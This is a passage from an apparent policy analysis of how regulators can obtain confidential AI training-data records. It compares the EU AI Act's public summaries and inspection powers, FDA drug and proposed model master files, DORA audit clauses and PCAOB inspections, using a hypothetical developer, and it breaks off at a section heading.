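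The bill uses the phrase "training data" only in a provision that limits the states. States could not impose new obligations on developers in certain areas, including any requirement to open training data to outsiders for audits of catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws this provision targets. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin. California's training-data summaries would probably survive, because AB 2013 does not concern catastrophic risk.

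## The EU AI Act: public summaries and the AI Office's power to inspect

The European Union's AI Act, like California's law, requires a public summary of training data. California gives nobody the right to check the summary against the records, but the EU Act lets a regulator demand them. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies.

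### Three levels of disclosure

A Q&A from the European Commission describes what developers must prepare for different readers. The Act and its annexes fill in the details.

| Reader | What the developer provides about training data | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary on the Commission's template | The template leaves out most confidential details |
| Companies that build the model into their own products | Documentation that includes the type and provenance of the data | The duty is subject to trade secrets and confidential business information |
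| The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Fuller documentation, including how the developer obtained and selected the data | Officials must keep it confidential |

Developers of free, open-source models also have to publish the summary, but they don't have to prepare the two sets of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers the Act associates with the most capable models.

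An NDA is probably most useful to a developer at the middle level, where a company buying a base model can ask where the training data came from. The supplier can reply that a news publisher's name is confidential business information. The buyer can then complain to the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for such companies, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

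### What the template asks

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must publish. The amount of detail required depends on the source of the data.

| Source | What the developer must name | What it can answer in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Each large one, with a link | The smaller ones |
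| Commercially licensed data | Nothing | Yes or no, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The main ones, if publicly known | The content of the rest |
| Scraped data | The crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and the websites that supplied the most content | The types of content and how the crawlers behave |
| User data | Nothing | Yes or no, and which kinds of service it came from |
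| Synthetic data | Any general-purpose models on the market that generated it | Other models, including the developer's unreleased ones |
| Other sources, such as commissioned writing | Nothing | A description |

The Commission said it aimed to require specific details only where people need them to exercise their legal rights, and otherwise to protect trade secrets. The Commission asks for little information about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the licences and already know about them.

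That reasoning works for a publisher that signed a licence, but not for a freelance journalist who never heard that a newspaper group had licensed its archive, or for an auditor trying to trace poisoned documents to a supplier. The summary does avoid a conflict with developers' contracts. Larkfield, the invented developer with a secret news licence, would tick "yes" and "text" without naming the publisher.

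A developer has to name any other private dataset in its public summary only if the public already knows about it, so the developer and a data broker can prevent its disclosure by keeping it secret.

The template requires far more detail about scraped data. A developer must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If Larkfield had scraped two million domains, it would have to list 200,000 as a large company but only 1,000 as a small one. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell the owners of unlisted sites, on request, whether they scraped those sites.

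The summaries reveal little about how much data developers used. For text, developers choose among three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own blueprint for the summaries, wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* argues that the Commission watered down much of the substance.

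The field for synthetic data is the most useful for tracing model lineage. Larkfield would have to name the chatbot whose answers it trained on, which California's law does not require. The Commission mentions distillation as something users and companies may want to know about. But developers don't have to report models they used only to clean or label data, and if they download a public dataset full of chatbot answers, they report it as a public dataset.

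### What developers have published

Developers had to publish summaries for new models from August 2, 2025, but the largest companies were slow to do so. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries in January 2026, along with a similar document from Microsoft. It found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

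The number of public summaries had reached 39 by August 7, five days after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December the lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 80. New releases explain some of the increase, but the prospect of fines probably explains much of it. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists another 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none.

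OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a large developer may reveal. The template's question about commercial licences has boxes for "yes" and "no", but OpenAI added a third, "Other", and ticked that. It explained that its partnerships may include rights to show partners' content to users, access to private archives, or both. Readers cannot tell from this answer whether OpenAI trained the model on any licensed archive, although elsewhere in the document it lists data from partnerships among the model's text sources.

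OpenAI could have answered "yes" without naming anyone, so an NDA is unlikely to be why it avoided doing so. It may have been thinking of its copyright cases, in which authors have argued that the existence of a market for training licences counts against its fair-use defence.

OpenAI also named none of the websites it had scraped. It gave only categories, such as academic and patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. A developer usually has no contract with a site it scrapes, so confidentiality agreements can't explain this omission either. In its template, the Commission asks for domain names and gives "example.com" as a model answer, though OpenAI might point out that the Commission's notice describes the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form".

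The summary is more informative about synthetic data. OpenAI named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as models that had generated some of it, and said it also used unnamed specialised models from third parties. OpenAI had earlier answered "Not disclosed" to a Foundation Model Transparency Index question about which models had generated its synthetic data. The two answers may concern different models, but the newer one suggests that OpenAI could have named at least its own models then.

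Bria AI, which makes image generators, published a very different kind of summary. It trained Bria 3.2 only on licensed data, so the template required it to disclose little. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the summary a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness.

Those grades measure how well Bria completed the template, not how far an outsider could trace its images. Blankvoort and colleagues scored summaries on up to 242 points, such as whether a developer had given its name and contact details, and did not penalise sections that didn't apply. A developer that licenses all its training data can therefore get a high mark without naming any supplier.

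Large developers have mostly done worse than small open projects. On the AI Accountability Lab's list, two small models from the French company Pleias got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+. Anthropic's graded models all got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In August the Lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. It also complained of vague wording, such as a statement that a company "may" filter out illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether the company did so for a given model.

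Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that training data transparency rules cannot produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning behind AI systems stay hidden. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare data disclosures with nutrition labels and find that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosures effective. Still, a list of websites would at least help a publisher work out whom to question, and most developers have not provided one.

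### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office can seek information beyond what a developer's public summary contains. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the documentation a developer must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* explains that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

If the documents are not enough, or if officials want to investigate systemic risks, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API (a connection for sending a model questions automatically) or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 does not expressly mention training data, so officials who wanted to read a licence or a dataset would more naturally use Article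 91.

A developer that refuses either kind of request, or gives misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, its spokesman said in September 2026 (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

According to the European Commission's notice, AI Office officials may verify whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but will not check whether it trained on particular works. The AI Office is therefore not a general auditor of training provenance. Epoch AI, for example, could not expect it to search OpenAI's training data for FrontierMath problems. Copyright and data-protection law determine whether a developer collected its data lawfully.

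Article 78 requires officials and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain. It also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need. The protection covers any person or company, including a developer's suppliers. Article 78 therefore limits what outsiders can learn from an inspection. The AI Office could read Larkfield's licence and confirm that its summary was accurate, but the public would still not learn the publisher's name.

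### Enforcement so far

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models they put on the market before August 2025. They can leave gaps in these summaries if the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, as long as they explain why.

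The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act, including rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office had contacted developers that had published no summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. These criteria may have spared companies that published a vague summary on time.

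Some developers of the most advanced models received separate requests about security and, among other things, how much access they give outside evaluators. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk also describes an open letter that month urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. As of early December, the Commission had announced no fine under these rules and no evaluation under Article 92.

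### Can a developer refuse because of an NDA?

If the AI Office asked Larkfield for its licence with the news publisher, Larkfield probably could not refuse on the grounds that the contract is confidential. The Act requires developers to supply the information requested, with no exception for promises to third parties, and Article 78 already protects the publisher's secrets. But no public ruling has settled this, since the powers are only four months old.

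Larkfield would do better to argue that the AI Office doesn't need the licence. Larkfield only has to state in the template whether it has licensed data, so an official could perhaps confirm this from an invoice or a redacted first page. The argument would be weaker if the official suspected that Larkfield had reported scraped articles as licensed ones to avoid naming the websites.

A compelled-disclosure clause would let Larkfield hand over the licence, but there may be a dispute about when the clause applies. Euractiv reports that companies must answer the Commission's formal requests, but that a company that ignores the first doesn't risk a fine for silence until after a second. A publisher might therefore claim that Larkfield disclosed the licence before it had to. A cautious developer could wait for the second request, but would lose some time and goodwill.

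A developer whose contract has no such clause must choose between a fine and a lawsuit, as under Illinois's law. Complying would usually be safer, since a supplier would struggle to prove that it had lost money because officials bound to secrecy read its contract.

A partner outside the EU could sue Larkfield in its own courts, but the lawsuit would not release Larkfield from its duty to the AI Office. An American court would have to decide whether a disclosure requested by a European regulator is "required by law" under the contract. A clause that allows disclosures required by any law or regulator should cover it, while one limited to American authorities might not. Developers who sell in Europe can avoid this doubt by naming EU regulators in new contracts.

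Foreign law can be a more serious obstacle than a foreign contract. China, for example, restricts companies from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and a partner's consent would not remove that restriction.

Larkfield also cannot hand over records it never received, such as those for its base model. If the partner that built the base model has put a general-purpose model on the EU market, the AI Office can question the partner directly. Otherwise, the Office may have no power to do so.

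### Modified models

A company that modifies another developer's model can become responsible for the result under the Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Anysphere says it used about three times as much computing to train Composer 2 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, which would put Composer 2 well above that threshold.

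The company making the changes has to summarise only the data it used for them. It must also name the model it started from, if that model was already on the EU market, and link to that model's summary "where available". If these rules apply to Composer 2, Anysphere should have named Kimi K2.5 by the time it put the product on the EU market, instead of leaving users to find out. A company whose changes fell below the threshold would not have to publish a summary, so its customers might never learn the base model's name.

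This limit is reasonable because the second company often knows nothing about the original data. But an outsider then has to assemble the training provenance from several companies' summaries, and if one is missing, the record is incomplete. SpeakLeash, a Polish project, described its Bielik model as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3-3B gave no details of the earlier model behind it. Blankvoort and colleagues assumed that the earlier model predated the rules, but were unsure what the law required in that case.

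The chain can be unclear even within one company. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab suggests that Sol might not need its own if OpenAI built it from Luna, but outsiders don't know whether it did. OpenAI also said that its disclosures for GPT-6 Astra apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission expects developers to update a summary every six months, or sooner if new training data changes it significantly, so OpenAI cannot rely on that statement indefinitely.

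The rules are harder to apply if the base model was never on the EU market, which may be the case if Larkfield's partner supplied it only to Larkfield under their secret agreement. The template would then not require Larkfield to name the model. But Larkfield would also lose the concession that lets a company summarise only the data it added, because that applies only if the original model was already on the EU market. On a literal reading, Larkfield would have to describe all the data used to train the finished model, including data that only its partner has seen. Larkfield could try to argue that the partner put the model on the market by supplying it to Larkfield, but then it would have to name the model.

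Distillation creates a similar chain, because each developer names the models whose outputs it used and links to their summaries. The EU's disclosure rule, unlike one limited to American companies, applies to Moonshot if it offers its models in Europe. A complete summary for Kimi K2.5 would therefore have to name any general-purpose models on the market whose outputs Moonshot used to create training data. The AI Accountability Lab's list contains no summary for any Kimi model or for Composer 2.

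## Drug master files: supplier secrets that only the regulator reads

Larkfield could not give the AI Office the training records for its base model because its partner never shared them. Drug companies often have the same problem. A company that makes tablets may buy the active ingredient from a chemical firm that won't reveal its process, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs to know about that process before it approves the tablets. The usual solution is a drug master file, which contains confidential information that the supplier sends directly to the FDA.

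This arrangement doesn't override any contract between the supplier and the drug company. The supplier discloses its own secrets because it wants to sell the ingredient.

### How a master file works

The rule is section 314.420 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which FindLaw reproduces. In practice it works as follows:

1. The supplier sends FDA the file. It can cover an ingredient and the materials used to make it, packaging, or additives such as colourings and flavourings.
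2. The supplier authorises a drug company in writing to rely on all or part of the file. It can limit the permission to particular drugs. The file must contain a complete list of the companies with permission and what each may cite.
3. The drug company cites the file in its application to FDA, identifying the material by name, reference number, volume and page.
4. FDA's reviewers read the cited material as part of their review of that application. They don't ordinarily review a master file at any other time, and according to FDA's *Drug Master Files Guidelines*, the agency never approves or disapproves one.
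5. If the reviewers find problems, they send the details to the supplier and tell the drug company only that the file has deficiencies.
6. If the supplier later adds, changes or deletes anything in the file, it must notify every authorised company in writing.

Permission to cite a supplier's file does not include permission to read it. An authorised drug company is subject to the same disclosure regulations as the public, so it cannot get the supplier's process by asking FDA for it.

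The FDA publishes a list of drug master files, updated quarterly, that gives each file's holder, type and subject and whether it is active. A patient could find out from the list that a chemical firm has a file on a certain ingredient, but not how the firm makes it.

### Numbers and weak points

FDA's *List of Drug Master Files (DMFs)* covers files received by the end of 2025, with file numbers up to 43,437. Fewer files than that are in use, because the list includes inactive ones.

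Fee records give a better idea of how many files come into use. A supplier pays a fee when it first authorises a generic drug application to cite its file, according to GMP Compliance's *FDA publishes current list of Drug Master Files (Type II)*. FDA's *GDUFA Type II API DMF Payment Receipts Report* shows 385 payments for active-ingredient files in fiscal year 2023, 264 in 2024 and 374 in 2025, so about a thousand of these files entered use for generic drugs in three years.

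FDA checks master files for active ingredients for completeness before generic applications can rely on them, and publishes the file numbers of those that pass. Pink Sheet's *Generic Sponsors Need To Increase Communications About Drug Master Files* reports that industry representatives complained to FDA about these checks. FDA replied that few companies scheduled a call after receiving a complete response letter, which tells an applicant why FDA will not yet approve its drug.

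A problem in a supplier's file can delay a drug's approval even when the drug company's own paperwork is perfect. The company cannot correct the file, and it may not know whether the problem is a missing page or a dangerous impurity in the supplier's product.

Generic drugs often take several rounds of review. In February 2026, only 18 of FDA's 64 full approvals came in the first round, according to Lachman Consultants' *OGD Releases Official February 2026 Statistical Report* (2026). For the last three months of 2025, FDA's *Generic Drugs Program Monthly and Quarterly Activities Report* gives a median approval time of about 26 months and a mean of about 36. These figures cover delays from all causes, including faults in the drug company's own application, so they don't show how much of the wait is due to master files.

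A supplier that changes its file must notify its customers, but the rule sets no deadline, and customers can't check whether a notice is complete because they can't read the file. FDA may also miss the change, because it normally reads a file only when reviewing an application. If a supplier altered its process without notifying its customers, the drug could stay on sale while the new version sat unread in the file. The approval statistics don't show how often suppliers give notice late.

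### Proposals to use master files for AI

The FDA has a similar system for medical devices, whose makers also buy parts from suppliers that keep trade secrets. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on extending that system to foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build into their products.

The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that FDA had already suggested a master file in 2024, in the minutes of a meeting about a device built on someone else's model. The law firm Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (July 2025) proposed the same for AI models that drug companies use. A drug company may need details of how another firm developed a model to justify using it, and the developer may be unwilling to share them. With a "model master file", the developer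 could give them to FDA instead.

Under FDA's 2026 proposal, a model developer could voluntarily send the agency a file of confidential information, which device makers could cite with the developer's permission. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists training data provenance among the file's possible contents, along with the model's architecture, known failures, test results for different groups of patients, and commitments about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

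A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared the proposal to the file of a company that makes gel capsules. The FDA needs to know what the capsule is made of, but the drug company that fills it doesn't.

The comparison may overstate how much a model developer would disclose. Innolitics describes the proposed contents as "model or system card information", and developers already publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its tests. An entry on training data provenance could be a full list of datasets with their licences, or a paragraph as vague as the summaries large developers have posted in Europe. For the file to contain anything worth keeping secret, FDA would have to specify the level of detail.

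The proposal is also far from being policy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) says the ideas for reviewing devices before sale appear to fit existing processes, but those for monitoring them afterwards may need new powers. Master files probably wouldn't need a new law, since the programme already exists. By November, FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

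### Analysis: master files for Larkfield's suppliers

FDA's proposal covers only medical devices, so the following example is a hypothetical analogy. Suppose a regulator had to approve Larkfield's model before Larkfield could sell it, and accepted master files on the same terms as FDA.

| | Licensed news archive | Borrowed base model |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | The publisher | The partner |
| What the file contains | A catalogue and fingerprint of each version delivered, evidence of the publisher's rights in the articles, and the licence | The datasets, their sources and rights, any models whose outputs the partner used, and the training logs |
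| What Larkfield files | The file number, the version it used, and records of how it filtered the text | The file number, the version it received, and records of its own further training |
| What Larkfield learns | Whether the file has deficiencies, and when the publisher changes it | Whether the file has deficiencies, and when the partner changes it |
| What the public learns | That the publisher has a file on a news archive, and whether the regulator approved Larkfield's model | That the partner has a file on a base model, and whether the regulator approved Larkfield's model |

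The base model is the closer match to a drug ingredient, because Larkfield has the model but doesn't know how it was made. The partner's letter of authorisation would in effect permit Larkfield to name the partner to the regulator, despite the secrecy clause in their agreement. The public list would not reveal their connection as long as the regulator, like the FDA, listed master file holders without their customers.

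With the archive, however, Larkfield has already read both the articles and the licence, so a master file would hide nothing from Larkfield except, perhaps, the publisher's contracts with its freelance writers. But it would solve Larkfield's problem with outsiders, because the publisher can show the archive to a regulator whenever it likes, even after the licence has ended and Larkfield has deleted its copy.

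One file could serve every developer that licensed the archive. The publisher could put each licence in a separate part and authorise each developer to cite only its own part, so that none learned what the others paid.

The partner's file might also have gaps. If the partner had promised secrecy to its data suppliers, those suppliers might have to file too, and the regulator would have to follow the references from one file to the next. A single supplier that refused to file could hold up Larkfield's approval, and Larkfield might never learn which one.

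Suppose the regulator's reviewers find in the partner's file that the base model was trained on questions from a public safety test that Larkfield had used to show its model was safe. They would write to the partner about the leak but tell Larkfield only that the file was deficient. The partner could correct its records, but the model would still have learned from the questions, and Larkfield would go on trusting an inflated score.

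The regulator would need to warn Larkfield that this test was unreliable, and could do so without revealing anything else about the partner's data. FDA reviewers might one day face the same situation, since according to Innolitics the 2026 paper names contaminated public benchmarks as a problem. A reviewer who had read a model's training records could tell a device maker to use another test, which the device maker could not have known to do on its own.

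### Why suppliers file

A drug master file is voluntary, but a supplier that refuses to provide one may lose its customer, because the FDA will not approve a drug without knowing enough about its ingredients. Most AI products need no approval before sale, so if Larkfield's partner refused to provide a similar file, Larkfield could still sell its model and the partner would lose nothing.

The incentive is weak even for medical devices, which often need FDA's permission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model alone. If tests of the device are enough, the manufacturer doesn't need the model developer's file. Medical devices are also probably a small part of a large developer's business, whereas a firm that makes drug ingredients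 depends on drug companies.

FDA acknowledges in its paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics suggests that developers could compete for medical customers by publishing the information in their model cards. That might work for test results and update policies, but a developer is unlikely to publish licences that its contracts require it to keep secret.

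A regulator that can demand documents, like the AI Office, would not have to rely on commercial pressure. It could send a request to Larkfield and accept a master file from the supplier in response. The supplier would then not have to give its secrets to Larkfield, though a supplier outside the regulator's reach could still refuse.

### Describing a dataset that changes

A chemical firm can describe its process as a series of steps with temperatures, quantities and limits on impurities. If it follows them, the next batch should be nearly the same as the last. A news archive changes every day as the publisher adds articles, corrects some and withdraws others. Under the drug rule, the publisher would have to notify its customers of every change to the file, which would make the important changes hard to find among the trivial ones.

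Fixed versions would solve much of this. The publisher could file a fingerprint of each version it delivered, and Larkfield could cite the one it trained on, much as a drug company cites a volume and page. Unlike a batch of chemicals, a digital copy can match its description exactly. Larkfield would need a new reference only when it trained on a newer version.

Deciding what counts as a defect is harder. FDA can set a limit for an impurity, and a drug company can test each delivery against it without knowing the supplier's process. No comparable limit exists for unlicensed articles or another company's chatbot output in training data, and Larkfield could not reliably detect either by testing the base model. A regulator would have to set standards for training provenance before its reviewers could call a file deficient for anything except missing information.

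Updates to a base model raise the same difficulty as changes to a drug ingredient, but can happen much faster. A device may use a model that runs on the model developer's servers, where the developer can replace it without involving the device maker. FDA asked how manufacturers should detect such changes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering responses that range from keeping internal records to seeking FDA's authorisation first.

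In 2024, an Innolitics author proposed that device makers repeat a fixed performance test every night to catch suppliers that change their models unannounced. This would be a useful check on whether suppliers give the required notice, because the test doesn't depend on their honesty. But the device maker or FDA would still have to ask the developer whether it had added a new dataset.

FDA can also inspect the factories that make drug ingredients and compare what workers do there with the supplier's file. A regulator that read only the partner's file would be relying on the partner's account of its own training data. To check that account, the regulator would need to see the partner's logs and data, which FDA's proposal for voluntary files does not appear to include.

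## Finance: audit rights written into contracts

A regulator that accepted confidential files from AI suppliers would still need a way to check them against the suppliers' logs and data. Financial regulators have had to solve a similar problem, because banks rely on outside companies for cloud computing, payments and much of their software. European law requires financial firms to write inspection rights into their contracts with these companies. American law gives bank regulators a direct right to examine the companies. Under American law, foreign companies can also be barred from US stock markets if American inspectors cannot check their auditors' work.

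### The clause that DORA requires

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology. Under Article 30, every contract with a technology supplier must oblige the supplier to cooperate fully with the client's regulators. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the contract must also include these terms:

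- The client, any auditor it appoints and its regulator have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit".
- They can copy relevant documents on site if the documents are critical to the supplier's operations.
- The supplier's other contracts and policies must not limit these rights in practice.
- The supplier must cooperate fully with on-site inspections and audits.

The term about other contracts goes further than an ordinary compelled-disclosure clause, which only lets a company obey the law, because the supplier promises its client that no other agreement will limit the client's audit rights. A bank and a cloud company cannot change an NDA that the cloud company signed with a software maker, so the software maker could still sue over a disclosure. But the cloud company has a strong reason to negotiate an exception with the software maker before it signs with the bank. The requirement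 can therefore affect contracts between companies that DORA does not regulate.

DORA also strengthens the client's bargaining position. A bank that asked for inspection rights on its own might lose a supplier to a less demanding rival. Because every financial firm in the EU must ask for the same rights, a supplier that refuses to grant them gives up all of those firms' business. DORA also requires firms to be able to end a contract if its terms stop the regulator from supervising them effectively.

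When banks share a supplier, an inspector sent by one bank with unrestricted rights might see another bank's data. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the client and supplier can agree on a different level of assurance. DORA also refers to pooled audits, which several clients share so that the supplier doesn't have to answer the same questions repeatedly. The smallest firms can leave inspection to an independent third party appointed by the supplier, and ask that party for information at any time. This is cheaper, but it lets the supplier choose its own examiner, as OpenAI did with its embedded evaluators.

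### Direct oversight of the largest suppliers

Few banks could audit Amazon or Microsoft thoroughly, even if their contracts allowed it. DORA therefore gives EU supervisors direct powers over suppliers they designate as critical. Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, and the supervisors used these registers to choose the first critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They named 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to the law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

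Under DORA, a lead overseer can demand these suppliers' contracts, copy their records, question their representatives and enter their premises. A supplier that refuses risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, that is at most about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million in total. The AI Act's maximum fine for the same company would be €3 billion, but under DORA regulators may also require financial firms to end their contracts with a supplier that opposes an inspection.

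The overseer can ask for information by "simple request", which the supplier may decline, or by formal decision, which is binding. As with the AI Office's requests, a supplier whose NDA permits only legally required disclosures should wait for a formal decision.

The overseer's powers are weaker outside the EU, where it can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities do not object. Otherwise it must rely on the documents it has and explain how the missing inspection affected its work.

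Little public evidence shows how many contracts now contain the Article 30 terms or how often clients have used them. The supervisors' announcement shows that firms filed registers of their contracts, but not that suppliers had agreed to the required wording. According to the announcement, examinations of the critical suppliers were still to come.

The word "unrestricted" has caused at least one legal difficulty. Someone who submitted a question to EU supervisors called the wording "very troublesome" because it seems to contradict a strict national law on communication services. EIOPA, the insurance and pensions authority, published the question. A supplier can negotiate an exception to an NDA, but not to a statute that protects other people's messages.

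### American examinations of banks' suppliers

American bank regulators do not need an audit clause to examine a bank's suppliers. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine services that an outside company performs for a bank "to the same extent" as if the bank performed them itself on its own premises. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Significant Service Provider Examination Program* (2025) reports that three federal agencies carried out 173 such examinations from 2020 to 2023, 55 of large suppliers that the agencies supervise nationally and 118 of smaller regional ones.

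Few people see the results. Regulators rate suppliers from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) and send reports on those rated 4 or 5 to their client banks. A bank can request the report on a better-rated supplier if it has a contract with that supplier. Two trade associations told the inspector general that banks struggled to get these reports and that the reports were out of date by the time they arrived. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, has since told its regional offices to try to answer requests within 45 days.

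A right to inspect suppliers is evidently not enough if the regulator has not decided what its inspections should achieve. The inspector general could not determine whether the examinations of large suppliers worked, because the FDIC had set no measurable goals for them. The agencies' process for choosing suppliers had also been highly subjective and poorly documented. The FDIC agreed to set goals by March 2026.

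According to CU Times (2025), the regulator of credit unions is the only banking regulator that cannot examine outside technology suppliers, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has warned about this since 2015. If a bank and a credit union bought the same AI system to assess loans, the bank's regulator could probably examine the developer's service, but the credit union's could not.

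### Giving a regulator privileged documents

Some of the most useful evidence about training data is in lawyers' advice. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers had written a memo doubting that its news licence allowed training. If the publisher sued, attorney-client privilege would normally let Larkfield withhold the memo. But according to the law firm K&L Gates, most American courts hold that a company loses the privilege against everyone if it gives a privileged document to the government, so Larkfield would have good reason to refuse a regulator's request for the memo.

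Congress removed this risk for bank supervision. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, submitting information to a bank regulator during supervision does not waive any privilege the submitter may claim. The rule covers "any person", so it appears to protect a bank's suppliers as well as the bank. It does not settle whether regulators can demand privileged material. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that regulators cannot.

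The rule also does not release anyone from an NDA. If Larkfield gave a bank regulator its partner's technical files, section 1828(x) would preserve any privilege in them, but the partner could still claim a breach of contract.

The statute covers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, federal and state bank supervisors, and foreign banking authorities. It does not cover the EU's AI Office or state attorneys general, because they are not banking authorities. Article 78 of the AI Act requires European officials to keep Larkfield's memo confidential, but an American court would decide whether sending it to them had waived the privilege. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a similar rule for AI regulators.

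Companies also need to trust the regulator to protect its own files. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* points out that some states do not treat bank examination records as privileged. Michigan's highest court held in 1934 that state officers could testify about what examiners had learned, despite a law requiring secrecy. Delaware, by contrast, strictly protects such records.

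### How American inspectors got access to Chinese audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after audit failures at companies such as Enron, and gave it authority over foreign accounting firms too. Its inspectors read a firm's work papers, the record of the evidence behind an audit.

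By 2022 the PCAOB was inspecting firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. Only mainland China and Hong Kong refused inspections, citing national security and confidentiality, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*. A Chinese accounting firm could not solve this by asking its client for permission, because the state's secrecy rules, rather than a contract, blocked the inspections, and more than a decade of negotiation failed to remove that obstacle.

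In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the act, companies would lose the right to trade on American markets if a foreign government prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from fully inspecting their auditors for three years in a row. The PCAOB determined in 2021 that China was obstructing it, which started the three-year count. More than 260 Chinese companies, worth about $1.3 trillion, had American listings, according to Axios' *With audit deal, China delisting risk ebbs — for now* (2022).

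The two countries signed an agreement on August 26, 2022. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out the three conditions that the board required for complete access:

1. The PCAOB alone chooses the accounting firms, the audits and the possible violations it examines.
2. Inspectors see complete work papers and can keep what they need.
3. They can interview, and take testimony from, everyone who worked on the audits.

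The Hugging Face investigators and Apollo's evaluators have had no such freedom at OpenAI.

The PCAOB tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, chosen from the types of audit that China had previously kept closed, such as those of large state-owned companies. They added one of the eight because of something a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. Chinese officials arranged the interviews and document transfers but, according to the PCAOB, withheld and redacted nothing. On December 15, 2022, the board withdrew its 2021 determinations. That month, Congress shortened the time allowed for any future obstruction from three years to two.

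### What the inspectors found

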